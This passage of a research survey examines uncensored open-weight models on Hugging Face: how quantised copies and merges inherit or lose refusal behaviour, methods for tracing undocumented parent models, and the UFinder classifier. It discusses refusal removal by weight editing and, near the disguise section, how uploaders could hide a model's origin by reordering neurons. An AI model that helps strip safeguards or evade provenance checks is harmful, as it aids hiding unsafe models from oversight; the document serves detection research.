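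These accounts work more like conversion services than developers. The mradermacher account runs a partly automated process and takes public requests, with about 3,000 discussions so far. Uncensored models make up only about 6% of RichardErkhov's output, according to 10a Labs. RichardErkhov's owner claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so the three accounts may represent only two groups.

The number of copies per original varies widely around the average of 2.4. One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of them, an average of more than nine per original. The average for all other producers is about 1.9. Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, which the company Venice.ai commissioned from a well-known maker of uncensored models, is at the high end with 73 copies.

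Passing labels from originals to copies is therefore very efficient. If researchers tested the survey's 3,471 originals, they would have a reasonable label for most of the 11,635 originals and copies together. But passing labels on also spreads mistakes, so a classifier that mislabelled the Venice model would get 74 repositories wrong.

A count of repositories is a poor estimate of how many different models exist. Two accounts may quantise the same original, and a single repository may contain half a dozen sizes. Comparing files wouldn't remove all the duplicates, because 4-bit and 5-bit copies of the same model contain different numbers. To count distinct models, a researcher has to group the copies under their original, which requires knowing each copy's parent.

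Repository counts also exaggerate how many downloads go to copies. Among the about two thirds of repositories whose format Sokhansanj could determine, quantised versions made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The figures are inexact because repositories with no sign of quantisation counted as full precision, but the gap is too large for misclassification alone to explain.

### Merges

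A merge's parents may have different labels. Konstanta-7B, one of the merges that Lin and colleagues tested, complied with 58.2% of the harmful prompts. Its parents, PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a and NeuralOmniBeagle-7B-v2, complied with 85.5% and 47.3% respectively.

The researchers describe merging as balancing the parents, and Konstanta-7B's result does lie between theirs, though about eight points below their average of 66.4%. GPT-4o scored the parents 4.69 and 3.83 for harmfulness and the merge 4.65. Konstanta-7B's answers were therefore nearly as harmful as those of the more harmful parent, although it was closer to the other parent in how often it refused.

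In Sokhansanj's study, the merged model XortronCriminalComputingConfig complied more often than any other model, including BlackSheep-24B, one of its parents. Sokhansanj suggests that merging can make an uncensored model even less safe. That may be true, but BlackSheep-24B was the only identified parent in the tests. Another parent might have been even more compliant than the merge, in which case the merge's compliance would fall between that of its parents. Sokhansanj also says that the Xortron model involved weight editing, which could explain the result without any effect from merging.

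Choudhary and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They merged their two Gemma fine-tunes at equal weight, using four common methods. They then retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, to match the size of the grading model's training set, and repeated the merges.

| Model | Jailbreaks refused, full refusal data | Jailbreaks refused, equal data |
|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 0.8% | 0.8% |
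| Refusal parent | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of the parents | 44.4% | 38.9% |
| Linear merge | 81.1% | 58.8% |
| SLERP merge | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3% | 29.2% |

With the full data, every merge refused almost as often as the refusal parent, and the average was wrong by 37 to 41 points. The reason is that merging averages weights, not behaviour. Let W₀ be the weights of the original Gemma model, and let d₁ and d₂ be the changes that the two fine-tunes made to them. An equal linear merge has the weights

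W = W₀ + ½d₁ + ½d₂

so it contains half of each change. Half of a large change may still be enough to make the model refuse, while half of a small change may have almost no effect. The refusal model's changes were four to five times as large as the grading model's in every layer.

The SLERP method moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the models here were so similar that the result was nearly the same. TIES discards small changes and, where the parents changed a weight in opposite directions, favours the larger change. It favoured the refusal model's change in 73.5% of these conflicts. DARE-TIES also drops some changes at random, which may explain why it lost most of the refusals once the refusal model's changes were smaller.

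The equal-data experiment doesn't isolate the size of the changes, because the retrained model also refused less often to begin with. The study covers only one small model and one pair of fine-tunes, but it shows that merging the same two parents can produce models that refuse from 29% to 69% of the same prompts, depending only on the merge method.

The refusal model dominated the merge in the full-data experiment, but merging can also spread uncensored behaviour. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on misalignment as well as expertise. If the size of the changes determines which parent dominates, a heavily trained uncensored parent could also dominate a merge.

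Merging can weaken a model's safety training even if nobody uncensored either parent. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-trained models with its pretrained parent. As the share of pretrained weights rose, scores on a test of toxic text fell towards those of the pretrained models. The paper argues that such a merge is "inherently at least as safe" as the pretrained parent. That is a reasonable expectation but not a guarantee, because the Gemma results show that a merged model's behaviour can be far from a simple average of its parents' behaviour.

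Averaging the parents is therefore unreliable for an individual merge. It worked fairly well across Lin and colleagues' group of 12, where the parents averaged 62.5% and the merges 65.8%, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a group average. It seems reasonable to give a merge its parents' label if they all share one, but if their labels differ, the merge should be labeled "unknown" until someone tests it.

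Merges with both censored and uncensored parents are common enough to matter. For example, llama-2-16b-nastychat combines Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat with an uncensored role-play model. SwallowMaid-8B-L3-SPPO-abliterated combines six models in three stages, and Lin and colleagues count only two of the six as uncensored. A majority vote among its parents would label it censored, but the researchers count it as uncensored.

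A list of parents also leaves out the merging method and the proportion of each parent. Lin and colleagues found 14 merging methods among 744 uncensored merges, with SLERP the most common and DARE-TIES second. Some uploaders publish these details in the model card. When they don't, even a researcher with accurate test results for every parent would have to guess how the merge behaves.

### How much relatives have in common

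A model's relatives can help when its own record is nearly empty. In their Atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues used family trees to predict scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model avoids common false beliefs. Only 300 of the about 17,500 connected models in the Mistral-7B family had a score. For each model without one, they averaged the scores of its nearest scored relatives, measuring distance by the number of links between models.

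| Method of prediction | Average error | Correlation with the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every model | 8.5 points | None |
| Nearest relative | 3.2 points | 0.856 |
| Five nearest relatives | 3.1 points | 0.885 |

Even one relative cut the error by more than half. With five relatives, the mean squared error was 23.5. It would have been about 10 if every miss had been the same size, so some predictions must have missed by much more than 3 points. The researchers could check the method only on models with known scores, so its accuracy for the other 17,200 is uncertain.

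The same paper filled in missing metadata by a vote among siblings (models with the same parent). This worked for groups of siblings that had no children of their own, which together made up 79% of the models. The vote gave the correct licence 85% of the time, compared with 49% for always guessing the most common one. For the type of relation, such as fine-tune or quantised copy, accuracy rose from 61% to 80%. The vote helps, but one wrong relation in five is a lot if the relation determines whether a model gets its parent's label. For example, a researcher who mistook a weight-edited model for a quantised copy would wrongly give it the parent's label.

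Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance across the whole Hub by comparing the words in models' metadata, giving rare words more weight. They looked only at fine-tunes. Members of the same family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings were on average more alike than parents and children. Their explanation is that fine-tuning tends to change metadata in the same direction. For example, many children drop the parent's support for other languages and list only English, which makes them resemble each other.

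Part of the similarity may come from how the Hub tags models. A fine-tune's metadata includes a tag with its parent's name, which siblings share but the parent doesn't have. Two siblings could therefore look alike in this comparison without having learned anything similar.

Neither kind of resemblance is good evidence that related models refuse the same requests. The two Gemma fine-tunes had the same parent, architecture and training settings, yet one refused 88.0% of jailbreaks and the other 0.8%. Their metadata could have been nearly identical apart from the dataset names.

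Benchmark scores have a similar weakness, because people who remove refusals usually try to preserve everything else. A successful weight edit should leave a model's score close to its parent's, so the Atlas method would predict the score well without detecting that the refusals were gone. Quantization can also reduce refusals unintentionally without lowering quality. In Kadadekar's tests, the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B that lost 68 points of refusal gained 8 points on a measure of text quality. Across the six models, none of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure showed a relationship with a consistent direction.

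The refusal rates of a model's relatives would be much better evidence than their benchmark scores. Researchers could apply the Atlas method to refusals by testing a few hundred models from one family and predicting each model's refusal rate from those of its nearest tested relatives. They would need to leave out quantised copies first, because otherwise a model's nearest relative would often be a copy of itself.

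## Identifying an undocumented parent model

Researchers can learn from a model's relatives only if they know which models those are, and most model cards don't name the parent. A developer's account of a model's origin can also be false. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) mentions Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. When the parent is unnamed or the developer's account may be false, a researcher can look for evidence of the parent in the model's weights or answers.

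Family detection finds the pretrained model from which an upload ultimately descends, while lineage recovery works out which models in that family descend from which others. Lineage recovery matters more here because an upload's immediate parent is a better guide to its refusal behavior than the original pretrained model is.

### Clues in the configuration file

The easiest evidence to obtain is in `config.json`. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), the file records the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the size of the vocabulary, which is the set of tokens a model can process. These numbers are hard to falsify because they have to match the weights.

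Vocabulary size is useful for ruling out parents. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 65,024 tokens for Falcon-7B and 131,072 for the later Falcon3-7B. Fine-tuning rarely changes the vocabulary by more than a few tokens, so a model with 131,072 almost certainly doesn't descend from Falcon-7B.

Matching vocabularies are much weaker evidence for a particular parent. *TokEval* (2026) gives the same size, 131,072, for Mistral-Nemo, which comes from a different developer. Developers also reuse whole vocabularies. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), eleven of the first twelve test models had a GPT-NeoX or GPT-2 vocabulary, although they came from several families.

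Also comparing the number of layers and attention heads in the configuration file narrows the list of possible parents but doesn't identify the right one. OpenLLaMA has the same dimensions as Llama, yet its developers trained it independently. The file usually doesn't help distinguish between models in the same family. It is mainly useful for reducing the number of comparisons. Three million models form about 4.5 trillion pairs, and a researcher can skip every pair whose dimensions don't match.

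### Matching weights to a family

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. Two models trained from scratch start from different random weights, so their weights are unlikely to match position by position, even if the models share an architecture.

Bin Adil and Aamir use this to check the `base_model` field. Their program downloads samples from fixed positions in a model's weights and compares them with samples from 37 well-known pretrained models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full file of about 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes without a graphics card. One of its four measures is the cosine between two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model with the same dimensions.

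In a test on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent elsewhere, the program chose the correct parent from eight candidates every time. It also made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a score that also separates true descendants from distilled models, which learned from another model's outputs without copying its weights. The score separated them perfectly on GPT-2 and some smaller networks, and correctly sorted ten public Llama 2 checkpoints into three related and seven unrelated ones. But swapping the two models being compared doesn't change the score, so it can't show which is the parent.

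### How MoTHer rebuilds a family tree

MoTHer (Model Tree Heritage Recovery) was an early attempt to recover both the links between models and the direction of those links. Horwitz and colleagues based it on two regularities in model weights.

The first is that close relatives have similar weights. For models u and v with L layers, the distance is

d(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

where ‖uₗ − vₗ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the weights of layer l. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of links between two models. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the researchers instead use the rank of the difference, roughly the number of independent directions in which the weights changed.

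Distance can't show direction, because it is the same from parent to child as from child to parent. For this MoTHer uses kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

Here w is a weight and μ is the mean weight of the layer. The four values −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. Eight zeros with one −2 and one 2 have a kurtosis of 5, because all the spread comes from two values. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis, summed over the layers, tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning. So if two models are closely related and the child was fine-tuned for a narrower purpose, the one with the higher total is probably the parent. The user must tell the program which kind of training took place.

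MoTHer then combines the two clues. It scores each possible arrow from one model to another by the distance between them, and adds a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance if the arrow runs from lower to higher kurtosis. A standard algorithm then finds the minimum directed spanning tree, which is the set of arrows with the lowest total score that gives every model except the root exactly one parent.

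Take an invented example with three models. A is a chat model, B is a fine-tune of A that lost its refusals, and C is a fine-tune of B. Suppose that the distances are 3 between A and B, 4 between B and C, and 5 between A and C, and that kurtosis is highest in A and lowest in C. The distance table has nine entries, including three zeros on the diagonal, and they add up to 24. The average is 2.67 and the penalty is 0.8. These are the four cheapest of the nine possible trees:

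| Possible tree | Distances | Penalties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 3 + 4 | 0 | 7.0 |
| B → A and B → C | 3 + 4 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| A → B and A → C | 3 + 5 | 0 | 8.0 |
| C → B → A | 4 + 3 | 1.6 | 8.6 |

The program would correctly choose the first tree. Without the penalty, it couldn't choose between the first, second and fourth, since all three use the same links. Choosing the third tree would be the most harmful mistake for a safety judgement, because C would appear to come directly from a model that refuses.

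This mistake is more likely if the step from A to B was small. Suppose A and B are 0.3 apart instead of 3, and the two rounds of training changed the weights in unrelated directions. C is then 4.00 from B and about 4.01 from A, so a tiny disturbance could make the program choose the wrong parent. Edits that suppress refusals but leave most of the model unchanged could well create this situation.

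### How well MoTHer works

Horwitz and colleagues tested MoTHer mainly on vision transformers, which are image models. Each test set had 105 models in five trees, and a link counted as correct only if its direction was correct. Accuracy was 100% for LoRA fine-tunes of varying rank, 96% for LoRA fine-tunes of equal rank and 94% for full fine-tunes. In a set that mixed LoRA and full fine-tunes, accuracy was 90% for each tree, although the paper also gives 83% for the whole set.

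The method also reconstructed all but one link among five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, mistaking version 1.4 for a child of version 1.3 when the two are siblings. The researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule for this family because its later versions became more general instead of more specialised. Someone who didn't know this about an undocumented family would have mistaken parents for children.

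*A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent et al., 2025) tested MoTHer on harder sets of models. Each set contained ten pretrained models with 12 descendants each, and the descendants differed in only one or two respects.

| Main difference between descendants | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 0.817 | 99.7% |
| Random seed | 0.092 | 98.7% |
| Learning rate | 0.083 | 98.7% |
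| Final layer | 0.075 | 98.7% |
| Optimiser | 0.000 | 98.6% |

F1 combines precision and recall, and here it equals the share of the 120 true links that MoTHer found. MoTHer found 98 when the descendants were successive snapshots of one training run, 11 when they differed mainly in their random seed, and none when they differed mainly in the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights). The accuracy figures are high only because nearly all pairs of models are unrelated. A program that predicted no links would have scored 99.3%, better than MoTHer in four of the five tests.

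Horwitz and colleagues had reported no such trouble with three fine-tunes that differed only in their seeds. But three models are a much easier test than 130, and the later result is more relevant to a hub where many people follow the same fine-tuning recipe.

### Comparing what models write

Other methods compare outputs instead of weights, so they also work on models available only through a company's API. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random text fragments to a suspect model and a possible parent, then measure how often both models produce the same next token.

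A fixed cutoff wouldn't work, because unrelated models also agree fairly often. The researchers therefore measure the suspect's agreement with a set of control models that aren't its ancestors. For each control, a z-test checks whether the suspect agrees significantly more often with the possible parent. If there are T fragments, agreement is μ with the parent and μᵢ with the control, and p is the average of the two, the usual test statistic is

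z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

If a model agrees with its possible parent on 60% of 3,000 fragments and with the closest control on 55%, z is about 3.9. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. With only 100 fragments, the same percentages would give a z of 0.7, which is too small to count as evidence.

Testing against many controls creates more chances for a false alarm, so the test uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values and applies stricter limits to the smaller ones. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.005 and the largest below 0.05. The test reports a parent only if every comparison passes.

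The test was evaluated on two collections with over 600 models in total, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 fragments, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Using more fragments increased recall but reduced precision, because the test also detected resemblances unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered even more. With just four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. A medical model, for example, may resemble another medical model more than any general control.

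In the main experiments, the possible parents were all pretrained models, so the direction of descent was known before the test began. Agreement is symmetric, so a researcher who found that two fine-tunes of Llama 3 agree unusually often couldn't tell whether one came from the other or both came from the same parent. *Stemma* (2026) also tests provenance from a suspect model's text replies, and reports only whether two models are related.

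Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compare many models at once with a method from population genetics. They ask each model to continue 128 pieces of text 32 times each, or 4,096 queries in total. If P₁(a|g) and P₂(a|g) are the probabilities that two models continue text g with a, their similarity is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where each sum covers all texts and continuations. The genetic distance is −log S. To compare models with different vocabularies, the researchers look only at the first four characters of each continuation.

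They applied this to 111 open and 45 closed models, and the resulting trees grouped most of the well-known families correctly. The trees have no root, so they don't show which model descends from which. They also put every model at the tip of a branch, even a parent such as Mistral 7B, which belongs at a fork with its descendants beyond it. The trees partly mixed the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, probably because their developers had trained on versions of the same web data. Similar outputs can therefore come from shared training text as well as shared weights, and only shared weights make one model another's parent in the sense of `base_model`.

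### Using a third model to find the direction

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third member of the family, called a witness, to try to infer which of two related models is the parent. Suppose that a parent has two children whose training changed the weights by 3 and 4 units in unrelated directions, and that the second child is the witness. The arrows from the parent to the two children form a right angle, so their cosine is 0. The arrows from the first child to the parent and to the witness have a cosine of 3/5, or 0.6, because reaching either model means undoing the first child's changes. The method chooses the model with the lower cosine as the parent.

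More generally, let ρ be the cosine between the changes made to the child and the witness, and let λ be the size of the child's change divided by that of the witness. The cosine seen from the parent is ρ, and the cosine seen from the child is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

The rule works if ρ is less than λ/2. Across 1,542 combinations of parent, child and witness, the median ρ was 0.0006, so the condition usually held.

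The researchers tested 176 language models from 16 families, and ran MoTHer on the same models.

| Task | Witness Overlap | MoTHer |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, supervised fine-tunes | 96.2% | 79.2% |
| Direction, preference-trained models | 91.4% | 53.3% |
| Direction, all fine-tunes | 95.3% | 74.4% |
| Finding the root of each family | 93.8% | 18.8% |

For preference-trained models, MoTHer got the direction right little more than half the time, which is hardly better than guessing. This is a serious weakness here because developers often use preference training to teach refusals. Witness Overlap did much better, and averaging over all available witnesses raised its accuracy to 99.4%.

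These results come from pairs already known to be parent and child. Telling such a pair from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The method also assumes someone has already identified the family. The researchers tried the test from Nikolić and colleagues for this step, and it found 146 of 160 true pairs with one false alarm in 2,400. The reference labels came from Hugging Face's metadata, so any false entry there would have counted as correct.

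A very light edit is a problem for this method too, because λ is then close to zero and even a slight overlap between the changes can break the rule. The wrong witness can also reverse the result. In the earlier example, where C is a fine-tune of B and B is a fine-tune of A, the right angle is at B, so using C as the witness would make B look like the parent of A. Li and colleagues avoided this in a separate experiment by telling the program which model was the root, and it put all five chains of three fine-tunes in the correct order. Most of the public models in their main tests were direct children of the root, which is a simpler structure than a fine-tune of a merge of an abliterated model.

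### Inferring the path from training examples

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method for inferring which model is the parent and which is the descendant without using their weights. It requires the probability that a model gives to each token of a prepared answer, and some services provide these probabilities. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's training answers, and the model's later descendants tend to keep the increase.

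For each possible parent, the main version of TRACE measures how much the log-probability of each task's answers changes between it and the child. A true parent should differ from its child on one task only, the one used to make the child. The score is the largest rise minus either the second-largest rise or the largest fall, whichever is greater. In this invented example, the parent learned mathematics and the child then learned translation:

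| Possible parent | Mathematics | Translation | Summarising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True parent | 0 | +0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Grandparent | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sibling trained to summarise | 0 | +0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| The child's own child, trained to summarise | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The program then looks for the directed tree with the highest total score, using the same algorithm as MoTHer. A second version, TRACE-Set, estimates which tasks each model has learned and looks for a parent that has learned one fewer task.

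The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models and measured how often each method chose the right parent.

| Method | With the actual training examples | With other examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge, the main version | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Similarity of outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Naming the root as every model's parent | 31.7% | 31.7% |

TRACE's advantage over simple output similarity nearly disappears without the training examples, which an undocumented model lacks. The user also has to know the root and have a list of tasks that includes every task used in the tree. In the same trees, weight distance found every link, though not its direction. TRACE is therefore more promising for models whose weights are private, and a researcher studying an open-weight model would do better to start with the weights.

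### Merges, quantised copies and disguise

| Method | Access needed | Direction | Merges | Quantised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | One small file | No | Can't separate parents with the same dimensions | Usually keeps the family clues |
| modelDNA | Samples of the weights | Only because the candidates are known ancestors | Recovers proportions from a list of candidates | Handles GGUF, abstains on GPTQ and AWQ |
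| MoTHer | All weights | Yes, but weak on language models | Preliminary test only | Lost under 1 point when half the models were 8-bit |
| Provenance testing | Text outputs | No | Names one parent at most | Depends on how far outputs change |
| PhyloLM | Text outputs | No | Left for later work | Resemble the original more in larger models |
| Witness Overlap | Weights of at least three relatives | Yes | Finds the shared root but not the contributors | Worked at 8 bits |
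| TRACE | Token probabilities | Yes | Excluded | Not tested |

The most useful result in *modelDNA* is for merges, because it gives the proportions, which uploaders often leave out. A merge is roughly a weighted sum of its parents, so the program can solve for each parent's share. The published recipe for Monarch-7B combines three models in shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the program recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply the candidate parents, and if a true parent is missing, the program may assign its share to more distant ancestors.

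No method has been shown to withstand someone who deliberately hides a model's origin. For example, an uploader can reorder the neurons in a network without changing any of its answers. The weights then no longer line up, so MoTHer's distances become meaningless. One of modelDNA's four measures is designed to survive such changes, but its developers don't claim to stop a determined evader. Reordering doesn't affect output tests, although further training to change the model's answers could defeat them. Nikolić and colleagues don't study this kind of evasion. Using weights and outputs together would at least make evasion harder.

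### What a recovered parent adds

Judging a model's safety requires knowing how someone modified its parent as well as which model the parent is. If a researcher finds that an undocumented upload comes from a Llama chat model, the distance between the two models' weights measures the size of the change but not its purpose. A small change could be an edit to suppress refusals or a brief fine-tune on cooking recipes. TRACE could help test whether the uploader used a particular public dataset, but only if the researcher already suspected that dataset.

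Identifying the parent is most informative when the model is a quantised copy, but modelDNA can't reliably distinguish quantised copies from light fine-tunes. At 4 bits or fewer, rounding changes the weights about as much as a light fine-tune does. modelDNA also misclassified the fine-tune Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b as a quantised copy because its cosine similarity to its parent was 0.9998. A light edit to remove refusals could cause the same error.

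Every method can also choose a parent only from the models it is given. Some parents are no longer on the Hub, and others were never uploaded. If someone removed a chat model's refusals, fine-tuned the result and published only the final version, a recovered tree would link that version directly to the original chat model.

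## Combining text, datasets and lineage in a graph

Knowing a model's parent helps little unless we also know whether the parent refuses harmful requests. The parent's card may be blank, but the parent has relatives and training datasets of its own, and some of those will have informative cards. UFinder, the classifier that produced the count of 11,598 uncensored models, uses these connections. Lin and colleagues call the principle guilt by association, meaning that a model is probably uncensored if its parent and training data are.

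UFinder takes every link from the README and the configuration file and doesn't inspect weights, so it can process thousands of models without downloading them. Lin and colleagues ran it on a server with a single graphics card. They posted their paper on 18 August 2025, and there is no later version on record. They plan to release the code and the list of models once the paper is accepted.

### Turning metadata into a graph

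A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, connected by arrows. UFinder's graph has a node for each of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, and arrows run from each source to anything made from it. For example, ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B has arrows coming in from its parent, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, and from the dataset toxic-dpo-v0.1. A merged model has an arrow from each of its parents.

Arrows can also run from a model to a dataset it generated. Someone used the uncensored model dolphin-2.8-mistral-7b-v02 to generate a dataset of racist text, so the graph can connect that model to any other model trained on the text. The `base_model` field doesn't cover such connections.

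UFinder also gives each node a vector, which is a list of numbers describing it. To make the vector, UFinder collects the README text, the names of any parents and datasets the README mentions, and the architecture and parent name from the configuration file. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open-weight model built for this purpose, converts this text into 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. UFinder then adds a short code that marks the node as a model or a dataset.

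The vectors and arrows contain some of the same information, because a model's vector already reflects the names of its parents and datasets. Deleting an arrow therefore leaves some of its evidence in the vector, which affects how to interpret some of the results below.

### How the network weighs a node's neighbours

UFinder is a graph attention network. It builds a new vector for each node from the vectors of its neighbours, and learns during training how much weight to give each neighbour. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, introduced the version it uses, GATv2. For a node v and a neighbour u, the network first calculates a score:

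e(v,u) = aᵀ LeakyReLU(W[h_v ‖ h_u])

Here h_v and h_u are the vectors of the two nodes, and ‖ joins them end to end. W is a learned matrix that mixes the entries of the joined vector into a new vector. LeakyReLU leaves the positive entries of this new vector unchanged and shrinks the negative ones toward zero. The vector a is also learned, and multiplying by aᵀ means multiplying each entry of the LeakyReLU output by the matching entry of a and adding up the products, which gives a single number.

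The network then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

α(v,u) = exp(e(v,u)) / Σ exp(e(v,k))

where the sum covers every neighbour k of v. The node's new vector is the weighted sum of its neighbours:

h′_v = Σ α(v,u) V h_u

where V is another learned matrix and the sum covers every neighbour u. (Lin and colleagues' printed formulas have W in both places, but the joined vector is twice as long as h_u, so the two matrices can't be identical. They also omit a nonlinear function that Brody and colleagues apply to the sum.) A node has to count as one of its own neighbours, because otherwise UFinder would ignore what a model's own card says.

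ToxicHermes can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose the scores are 2 for the toxic dataset, 1 for the parent and 0 for the model itself. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that each V h_u is one number, positive for signs of an uncensored model and negative for signs of refusal training. The dataset has 3, the parent has 1, and the model itself has −1 because its card includes the tag "rlhf". The new value is

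0.67 × 3 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.09 × (−1) = 2.16

UFinder then uses one of two small neural networks to turn the new vector into probabilities. One network classifies models (censored or uncensored) and the other classifies datasets (moderated, de-aligned or toxic). Each node gets its most probable label. If 2.16 were the final score for "uncensored" and the score for "censored" were 0, the probability of "uncensored" would be about 90%. With equal weights, the score would have been 1 and the probability 73%. Attention helps in this example because it gives the toxic dataset more weight than a misleading tag.

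Training adjusts the learned numbers to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%.

GATv2 differs from the original graph attention network, GAT, in the order of these operations. GAT scores a neighbour u of node v as LeakyReLU(a₁ᵀVh_v + a₂ᵀVh_u). The first term is the same for all of v's neighbours, and the second depends only on u. So if a well-known chat model outranks a toxic dataset for one of their shared descendants, it outranks the dataset for all of them. GATv2 can change the ranking depending on the text of the descendant's own card. Brody and colleagues also found that GATv2 is much more robust to false links, which would help if uploaders sometimes name the wrong parent.

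Brody and colleagues define a node's neighbours as the nodes with an arrow pointing to it. If UFinder follows this definition, a model receives information from its parents and datasets but not from its children. A grandparent's information reaches the model only if the network repeats the calculation in a second layer, and Lin and colleagues don't say how many layers the network has.

Neither formula has a term for the type of relation. A quantised copy and a weight-edited version of the same chat model each have one arrow from the same parent, although the copy usually keeps the parent's refusals and the edit is meant to suppress them. UFinder can tell them apart only by their text. It can tell a merge from a copy only by their text and the number of incoming arrows, which is usually higher for a merge. If someone edits a model's weights and uploads the result with the parent's card unchanged,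 UFinder has the same inputs as for a plain copy with that card, so it must give both the same label.

### The reference labels

The researchers took the labels for training and testing UFinder from the models' records. They collected 1,825 uncensored models, some from the "uncensored" list on LLM Explorer, a directory website, and the rest from the Hub, where the models' cards have the tag "Uncensored". They kept all 352 from the directory and drew 866 of the others at random, for a total of 1,218.

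For the censored examples, the researchers started with models from official organisations, such as well-known companies and non-profits, because these are more likely than individuals to vet a model before release. Two professionals spent five days reading the model cards for claims of a safety process, looking for reinforcement learning from human feedback, direct preference optimisation, and SteerLM, a related method. The researchers kept the 1,218 models on which both readers agreed. Agreement between the readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92.

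In practice, a reference model is labelled uncensored if its uploader or a directory used that word, and censored if an organisation described a safety process. The second criterion is fairly loose, because all three methods can make a model more helpful without teaching it to refuse, and the uploader of ToxicHermes used one of them to teach a model not to refuse. The labels for the 171 reference datasets also came from descriptions.

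### Accuracy compared with simpler methods

Lin and colleagues tested UFinder with five-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled examples into five parts, trained UFinder on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on each part once. They compared it with two methods that don't use the graph and five that process it differently. The error counts in the table follow from the published accuracy.

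| Method | Accuracy on models | Errors among 2,436 models | Accuracy on datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 74.2% | 629 | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B reading the metadata | 85.4% | 355 | 70.8% |
| Label propagation | 87.0% | 318 | 61.2% |
| HAN | 93.2% | 166 | 61.4% |
| GCN | 98.3% | 41 | 82.7% |
| GAT | 98.6% | 34 | 91.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 98.8% | 29 | 77.0% |
| UFinder with models only, or datasets only | 98.3% | 41 | 88.9% |
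| UFinder with GATv2 | 98.85% | 28 | 91.4% |

UFinder is clearly better than both simple methods on these examples. But it had a large advantage because it trained on about 1,950 labelled models in each round, while the Llama model was given only a definition of "uncensored" and the record of one model at a time. The Llama model also dates from 2024, and a current one would probably read model cards better.

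Keyword matching seems to have failed mainly by labelling censored models as uncensored. The published precision and recall are averages over two classes of equal size, so an accuracy of 74.2% with an average precision of 82.6% means that the method classified nearly all of one class correctly and only about half of the other. At least 866 of the uncensored models had "Uncensored" as a tag, so a search of their metadata should have found far more than half of them. Most of the errors were therefore probably in the censored class. If so, about half of the official cards must have contained one of the 15 search terms, perhaps in a warning about unsafe output.

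Label propagation spreads known labels along the links without using any text. Its 87.0% accuracy is good evidence that related models tend to have the same label, at least in this sample. Adding text raised accuracy to over 98% with four of the five neural networks. The exception was HAN, a method for graphs with several kinds of nodes and links.

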